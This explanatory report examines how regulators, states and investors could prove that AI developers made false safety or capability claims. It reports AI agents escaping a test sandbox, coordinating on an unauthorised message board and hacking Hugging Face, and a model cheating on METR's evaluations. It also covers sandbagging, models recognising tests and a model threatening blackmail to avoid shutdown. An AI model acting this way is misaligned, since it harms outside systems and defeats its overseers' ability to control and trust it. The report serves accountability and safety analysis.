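| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons in schools and flagged harmless items | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
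| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It never tested whether the product matched a lawyer | $193,000 and a ban on unsupported claims |
| Workado, 2025 | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test on general text found 53% | Ban on unsupported claims |

All three companies settled. The FTC could check their claims against a test, or point out that there had been no test. A claim like "our model is safe" would be much harder to check, although the FTC could still ask what evidence the developer had.

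The FTC has since become more cautious about restricting AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. But on 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October the agency sent demands to both companies. An inquiry is not an accusation, and such investigations can take years, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

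### Florida, then nine more states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The state alleges that OpenAI assured users the chatbot was safe while suppressing internal warnings. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, four of the ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, two negligence, two product liability, one fraudulent misrepresentation and one public nuisance. The state wants damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

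To win on fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida must prove that the defendants knew their statements were false. The deceptive-practices counts do not require that proof, so a court could find the same assurance unlawful under one count and lawful under another.

In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six orders the state wants. One would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. Another would stop it from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, which is far more than consumer-protection cases usually seek. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law Florida cites allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state",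 while OpenAI develops its models elsewhere.

Florida used OpenAI's warnings as evidence. Its motion quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep control of them. Such warnings help show that the company knew about the danger, but they weaken the claim that it hid it. The state's argument is stronger if it can point to specific assurances to ChatGPT's users that contradicted Altman's warnings.

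OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company. OpenAI had earlier tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the injunction request in late October without mentioning a ruling.

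On 14 October eight more states filed separate lawsuits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and preys on teenagers, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later (Brewer, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026).

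Of these allegations, the one about safety testing is most like the deceptions in the emissions and aircraft cases, but whether testing was "adequate" is a matter of judgement. If OpenAI said it ran a particular test before release, a court can check whether it did. But if it said only that it tests its models carefully, the states will have to show what a reasonable parent would take that to mean and how far the testing fell short.

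The eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger limits on subjects such as suicide, but Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of these limits did not work as intended. Even if they all worked, they would not be a defense to a claim that OpenAI misled parents before August, though a judge could see less need for an injunction.

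No court has decided whether any of these allegations are true. The states have some reason to expect a settlement, because Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram after nearly every state brought claims against it. That agreement ended a trial (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement with OpenAI could change ChatGPT without establishing whether the company lied.

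### The attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit is about OpenAI's research more than its chatbot. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment (a sandbox). AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

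METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

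Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this the next day and later called the attack a "warning shot".

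OpenAI says no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. If that is true, the company had no plan to break in that anyone at OpenAI could have lied about, but it could still have misled people about how well it controlled and monitored its tests.

### What California says was misleading

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. The SEC took more than three years to sue Volkswagen after the company admitted cheating. California could move faster partly because OpenAI and METR had already published much of the story.

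The California Attorney General calls several assurances misleading. The table lists each one with what the state alleges about it. The state has not yet proved any of these allegations.

| What OpenAI said, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
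| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out and causing damage | Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days; OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It monitored its models robustly | By its own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

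The last two allegations may be weaker than they look. A developer has to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model could do without them. Doing this in a sandbox is not deceptive if the company has disclosed it. The state will have a stronger case if OpenAI promised a safeguard that it knew was missing, or promised constant oversight when nobody was watching.

OpenAI's praise for its sandbox may have been reasonable if it came before any agent had escaped, but the company would have much less of an excuse if it repeated the claim after its staff had recorded dozens of escapes. The figure of 80 doesn't show how much staff knew when OpenAI made the claim, because the company may have discovered some of those cases only when it searched its records after July.

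The figure also depends on what counts as losing control. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI reported these cases itself and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. But Tom's Hardware mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so a broader definition would give a far larger number.

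California disputes OpenAI's claim about severity by citing an incident in Australia. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California says the agents' targets included foreign databases "storing sensitive health information", but a statistics portal might hold nothing about identifiable patients, so the seriousness of the incident depends on what the agent could read.

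The state also says that OpenAI and others identified such attacks only after July. If so, OpenAI could not have told Australia about the June access until at least a couple of weeks after it happened. OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models in September, but Tom's Hardware notes that none covered the Australian incident. When a developer's model enters someone else's computer system, SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the owner.

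### The dispute over the subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models.

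According to the state, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times.

Both accounts could be true, because a company can hold many briefings without handing over the internal records that investigators want. OpenAI may also have honest reasons for a thin answer, since companies often object to subpoenas as too broad and some of the records could help others build hacking tools. But OpenAI's records of the 80 cases are probably the best evidence of what its staff knew when the company made its assurances.

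The lawsuit gives California another way to get them. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the state can request internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can order OpenAI to comply. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may see little of it if the case settles before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which would allow them to bring their own cases later.

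### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state doesn't have to show scienter, only that the public was likely to be deceived. OpenAI could therefore lose even if everyone there believed the sandbox was secure.

The law can apply to statements well outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist accused Nike of lying in press releases and letters about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. California's Supreme Court held that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential customers about its own business. The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection. A court could treat OpenAI's safety reports and blog posts the same way.

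OpenAI could reply that its research sandboxes did not matter to people choosing a chatbot. Nike's critics could say that some shoppers refuse to buy from sweatshops, but someone using ChatGPT to plan a holiday may never have thought about how OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills. This may be a serious weakness in California's case, because most of the people an escaped agent would endanger are not OpenAI's customers. The state can answer that business customers care whether a supplier can control its own software.

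An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks another law. California alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without authorisation, which would ordinarily be a computer crime if a person did it deliberately. It is less clear how computer crime laws apply when no employee chose the target or knew about the break-in.

The second claim, public nuisance, requires no false statement. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger OpenAI's tests posed to internet users outweighed the tests' social value. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a similar claim against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was poisonous. The companies eventually paid $305 million.

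Lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, whereas most of the harm California fears from OpenAI's agents has not happened. Courts also disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that the law did not cover the company's marketing of opioid painkillers. But California wants a court to prevent future harm as well as punish past conduct, and judges can order someone to remove a danger before it injures more people.

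#### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would each owe at most $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading assurance, each would owe at most $2.5 billion.

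California courts decide case by case how to count violations. In a lawsuit over Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted individual brochures and other communications, arrived at about 275,000 violations, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022. Under this method, a company that repeats a false claim widely can owe a large sum even if the penalty per violation is low.

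California also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It will be hard to say which profits came from unsafe testing. The injunction the state is seeking may matter more. It would require OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge would need to define these requirements precisely enough to check whether OpenAI had complied, and might need help from outside experts.

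OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak answer to the deception claim, because other developers' escaped agents would not make OpenAI's assurances true. It is more relevant to the public nuisance claim, where a judge must decide whether the testing was unreasonable. If nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably, OpenAI can argue that it did what a careful developer would have done. The state can answer that a careful developer would have stopped the tests or told the public about the uncertainty.

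As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Why the lawsuit does not rest on SB 53

A violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim of "unlawful" business practices, but the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, probably because the law's terms fit the facts poorly.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and a general promise that sandboxes are secure may concern neither. OpenAI could also rely on SB 53's good-faith exception, which the Unfair Competition Law does not contain.

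SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the older laws, but it does not expressly let the attorney general ask for an injunction. Under the older laws, California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework might still be useful. California already alleges that the company failed to follow internal policies, but SB 53 holds a developer only to its published framework, and OpenAI may not have published some of those policies.

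### What OpenAI promised in 2025

OpenAI had made separate promises directly to California. It began as a nonprofit, and when it wanted to reorganise to attract more investment, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan in order to protect its charitable purpose. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* reports that in September 2025 the two attorneys general urged OpenAI's board to "amplify safety".

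Bonta let the restructuring go ahead that October. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general said at the time that OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

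These commitments could be easier to enforce than a public assurance. If OpenAI agreed that a committee would review each model, the state could ask which models it had reviewed and when, without having to prove that anyone was deceived. But a review shortly before release would come too late for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since one of the models involved was still unreleased. The agreement would have helped only if the committee also had to approve the sandbox before the hacking tests began.

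## When is an AI developer's claim to investors fraud?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns what the company told the public. Enforcers who protect investors have so far brought simpler cases, mostly against small companies whose AI did not exist or did far less than they claimed. Lawyers call such misrepresentation AI-washing.

### Companies that exaggerated their AI

| Company | Claim | What enforcers found or alleged | Result |
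|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not used the data that way | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop; no penalty |
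| Nate, 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Workers overseas completed them by hand | Criminal charges and an SEC lawsuit against the founder |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Customers were waiting to use its marketplace for AI models | The waiting list did not exist | Injunction; former chief executive to pay a $50,000 penalty and $50,000 in disgorgement, plus interest |
| Cryptoaiml, September 2026 | Its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It made no trades | Lawsuit pending |
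| TSAI Pro, September 2026 | Investors could rent AI trading bots for guaranteed profits | The bots did not exist | Lawsuit pending |

Investigators could bring all of these cases without understanding how an AI model works. They could ask GenesisAI for its waiting list, or count the people taking Presto's orders. Prosecutors say Nate's founder told investors that the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically when the true figure was close to zero. He also allegedly restricted access to the real figure inside the company, which would make it hard for him to say he had misunderstood the technology. The SEC needed to show only negligence in the Presto case because it used Section 17(a)(2).

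According to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. On 30 October its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was watching AI companies' disclosures. If they fell short, he said, "then enforcement will be present" (National Law Review, 2026).

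Woodcock's warning may concern companies' finances more than safety. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) predicts that the next cases could involve companies with real AI but finances that are hard to follow. In the law firm's example, a technology company invests $5 billion in an AI start-up, which spends much of it on the investor's cloud computing. The arrangement can be lawful, but shareholders may not realise how much of the investor's revenue depends on money it supplied.

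Private investors have been more active than the SEC. Legal 500 reports that their AI-related class action filings have increased each year, and that the trend continued in 2026. Their complaints often concern risk disclosures and what a company's technology can do, and a frontier developer is most likely to mislead someone about these same subjects.

### When the AI is real

Frontier developers do have AI, so a fraud case against one would depend heavily on the exact wording of its claims about how well its models work or how dangerous they are.

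#### "Our models are safe"

A company's general praise for its AI is usually too vague to be fraud. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio considered a suit against Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to assess borrowers. The judge dismissed some of the company's general praise for its AI as puffery but let shareholders sue over more specific claims about how well it performed. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed a suit over Elon Musk's statements about Tesla's driving software, partly because several of them were about future plans.

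The developer takes a bigger risk if it knows of a serious reason for doubt and keeps it from investors. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that models may notice when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Suppose another developer's safety team reaches the same conclusion, but the company tells investors only that it believes its models are safe. Under *Omnicare*, that statement could mislead investors even if the belief is sincere, because they would assume that the company had a reliable way to check.

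#### "We test before release"

A court can check the statement "We test before release" against the developer's records. If the developer ran no tests, the statement is false. More often the developer will have run some, and the dispute will be about what a reasonable investor would take "test" to mean. Suppose a developer plans 40 safety tests but releases the model after finishing only 25. The statement is still literally accurate, but it would probably mislead investors if the company had also described all 40 tests as part of its release process.

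A warning to investors protects a developer only against claims about the risk it describes. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may not discover some capabilities until after it has released a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also told them it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and might get them wrong. Those warnings would make it hard to sue over a danger that careful tests had missed, but they would not protect a developer that had skipped the tests it claimed to have run.

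Investors have a financial reason to care about skipped tests. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. A test that might delay a release or force the company to withdraw a model could greatly affect the share price.

#### A benchmark score from a favourable setting

Suppose a model solves a programming problem 30% of the time. If the developer gives it five independent attempts and counts any success, its success rate rises to about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Both figures are accurate, but a developer that advertises 83% without mentioning the five attempts is telling a half-truth, because the model will usually fail when a customer tries once.

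In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. It mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

Disclosure in small print is a partial defence. Meta could also have argued that the score was immaterial, since it earns nearly all of its money from advertising and one model's ranking would hardly change the company's value. A start-up raising money on the strength of a single model could not make that argument.

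#### "An incident could happen", after one has

Companies list possible dangers in a section of their filings called "risk factors". In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the bug in its next two quarterly reports, and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened.

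The same court went further in 2023, in a suit by Facebook's investors. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could damage its business, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already misused some. Facebook argued that its business had not yet been harmed, but the court let the suit continue. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

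Other courts are more forgiving. In a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future that don't describe the present. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be unwise to rely on that view, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

### What Anthropic told investors about its incidents

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning in the filing that Anthropic's models could gain access to other people's systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had already got into real computer systems without authorisation in three incidents that the company reported on 30 July. The models were running without some of their safeguards for an evaluation,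 and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet.

Saying only that harms "could" happen would have been legally risky for Anthropic in the Ninth Circuit. But its filing also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous models may do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the filing also described a case of misuse from September 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets and broke into a few of them. An investor who read these passages would know that the risks were not hypothetical.

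The warning about safeguards is harder to judge. Anthropic told investors that people might get around its safeguards or that staff might accidentally disable them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few outside contractors had already obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no filter blocking dangerous biological requests.

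If the filing left this episode out, a shareholder could compare the omission to Alphabet's silence about the Google+ bug. Anthropic would have two good answers. It described the episode in a public Risk Report, so investors may already have known about it. The contractors also took no customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a judge might decide that the episode was not material.

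Shareholders could also ask whether the incidents Anthropic disclosed were the only serious ones. In a follow-up letter on his office's website, Texas congressman Greg Casar listed questions that he said the company had not fully answered. He asked whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds. Failing to answer these questions does not prove that the filing is misleading, but it would become important if staff knew of another serious incident that Anthropic had not disclosed by the time it sold its shares.

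### How a stock market listing changes the risk

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). It can now face claims under Section 11, and shareholders will have more statements to challenge because it must report regularly.

Investors could claim billions of dollars over a misleading IPO filing. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the filing had hidden a serious incident and the price had fallen to $60 when the truth came out, buyers who still held their shares could have claimed up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion if they held every share sold.

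Section 11 offers much less to people who bought on the market above the offering price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day. Someone who bought at that price and sold at $90 would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11, because the purchase price used to calculate losses can't exceed the offering price. That buyer would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

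In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it too had submitted a confidential draft registration statement (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI has since moved its expected offering to the first half of 2027, and meanwhile it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). The public may never see what OpenAI tells the private investors.

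Going public can also make a developer less careful. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had been right to wait. Anthropic's managers would then have to defend the delay to impatient shareholders every quarter.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to describe them. Securities law does not require one. According to CBS News, Anthropic did warn shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

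### Saying different things to investors and regulators

Investors reward a developer for having a powerful model, but more powerful models face stricter safety rules. A developer therefore has a reason to emphasise its model's abilities when it raises money and to play them down when it reports on risk. Anyone who can read both accounts can check them for contradictions.

Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks with ordinary settings, and 28 with the best tools and prompts its developer can find. The developer tells investors that the model completes 70% of the tasks and tells a regulator that it completes 30%. Both figures come from real tests, but each audience got the wrong one. Most customers will use ordinary settings, so investors need the lower figure to judge what the product is worth. The regulator needs the higher figure because a determined criminal would also look for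 the best tools and prompts.

A comparison like this proves little unless both statements concern the same model at the same time and under the same conditions. For example, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga (2026)). The company was less sure of this than before, because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

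In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the registration statement as Anthropic telling investors that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. This does not contradict the Risk Report, which described the current speed of research, not future plans. Anthropic would have contradicted the report if it had told investors in August that AI had already tripled the speed of its research.

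A developer that sells itself on safety also has less simple incentives. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Investors can take a frightening warning as a sign that the technology is powerful, and the warning gives the company some protection if something goes wrong. Thezvi thinks Anthropic still played down the danger in its filing to sound more like a normal company.

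A promise is harder to test than a figure. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would pace its work, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic had told investors that continuous releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The company could honestly believe both statements if it expects its safety work to keep up with its releases.

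Rushing out a model later would not by itself make Amodei's promise fraudulent. A shareholder would need evidence that he did not mean the promise when he made it, such as an internal plan to release models on fixed dates whatever the safety team found. The promise came after the offering, so people who bought in it at $83 could not have relied on the promise. Those who bought later could try to sue under Rule 10b-5, though Anthropic would probably argue that "confidence" is too vague for anyone to rely on.

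## How could a false claim be proved about a model that cannot be fully inspected?

To prove that a developer lied about a model, an investigator has to establish both what was true of the model when the company made its claim and what people at the company knew, because the two can differ. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in one of its classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests). If the company had said during those months that the filter had no gaps, the statement would have been false, but nobody there would have known.

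In a civil case, the government generally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be right, but a criminal case requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is hard to provide when experts disagree about the technology.

### What a test can prove

A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network without cheating has the ability to do so, but one that fails may still have it and have needed better tools, clearer instructions, more time or another attempt.

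Even a long run of failures does not prove that a model cannot do a task. A model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. At that rate, a criminal who let the model try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Some false claims are much easier to disprove than others. If a developer claims that its model cannot do something, one genuine success refutes the claim, and anyone with access to the model can produce it. If a developer exaggerates what its model can do, it can always respond to a failed test by saying that the investigator used the model badly. The investigator then has to repeat the developer's own test with the same settings and show that it doesn't produce the claimed result.

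Safeguards also change the result. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, according to METR (2026). The final model is the right one to test for what an ordinary customer could do, and the railfree version is the right one for what someone who stole the model could do.

Developers often adjust a model's safeguards until shortly before release, so outsiders may have tested a version that no customer ever uses. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public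 had only its statement to rely on.

### One model, three scores

METR's June test also shows how much a model's measured capability depends on scoring. METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model with an 11-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person 11 hours.

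METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
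|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Quoting either that figure or the 11-hour figure without its scoring rule would be a half-truth, especially as METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

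METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If those scores had been wrong, METR's conclusion might have been wrong too.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the lower "High" level for self-improvement. METR's finding is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it, because a model below Critical can still be High. An investigator has to check which of the two statements an outside expert supported.

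### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave differently because they detect a test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though less well than people. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

Sandbagging is harder to measure, because testers have to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. In an exercise that AISI ran in 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. Extra training usually brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming. This training also requires far more access to a model than the public has.

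Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. But a model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. METR credited OpenAI with not training its model in ways that would encourage this.

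METR also warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A developer could therefore publish a better safety score in good faith without knowing whether the model misbehaved less or was only caught less often.

Courts may be sceptical of this evidence. Federal judges can exclude an expert's testimony if it does not rest on reliable methods, and a developer's lawyers would have grounds for a challenge. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes AISI researchers who complained in 2025 that many tests for secretly disobedient models relied on "anecdotal evidence" and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, an Anthropic model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and tried repeatedly. Such a test can disprove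 a claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

### How far the comparison with Volkswagen goes

Volkswagen's rigging of its diesels to pass emissions tests is the obvious precedent for a model that behaves well only when tested, but most of what made the rigging provable is missing for AI models.

| | Volkswagen's diesels | An AI model |
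|---|---|---|
| Standard | A legal limit on nitrogen oxides | Often only a threshold that the developer wrote |
| Measurement in real use | Anyone could hire a car and measure its exhaust on the road | Outsiders can test a released model, but not one that never leaves the company |
| How it recognised a test | Engineers wrote instructions for it | It may have learned to in training, without anyone intending it |
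| Inner workings | Code that specialists could read | Billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret |
| Repeating a test later | Cars wear out and differ from one another | An exact copy will do, if the developer kept one |

Because there was an agreed emissions limit, nobody could argue that the result was acceptable once engineers had found a Jetta emitting at least 15 times that limit. With an AI model, two experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. A court would have to choose between the experts unless the developer had promised to act at a specific score.

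Records of what the model did in real use are the closest equivalent to a road test. Investigators could compare them with the test results and look for large differences, but the developer holds most of the records, and all of them if only its own staff use the model.

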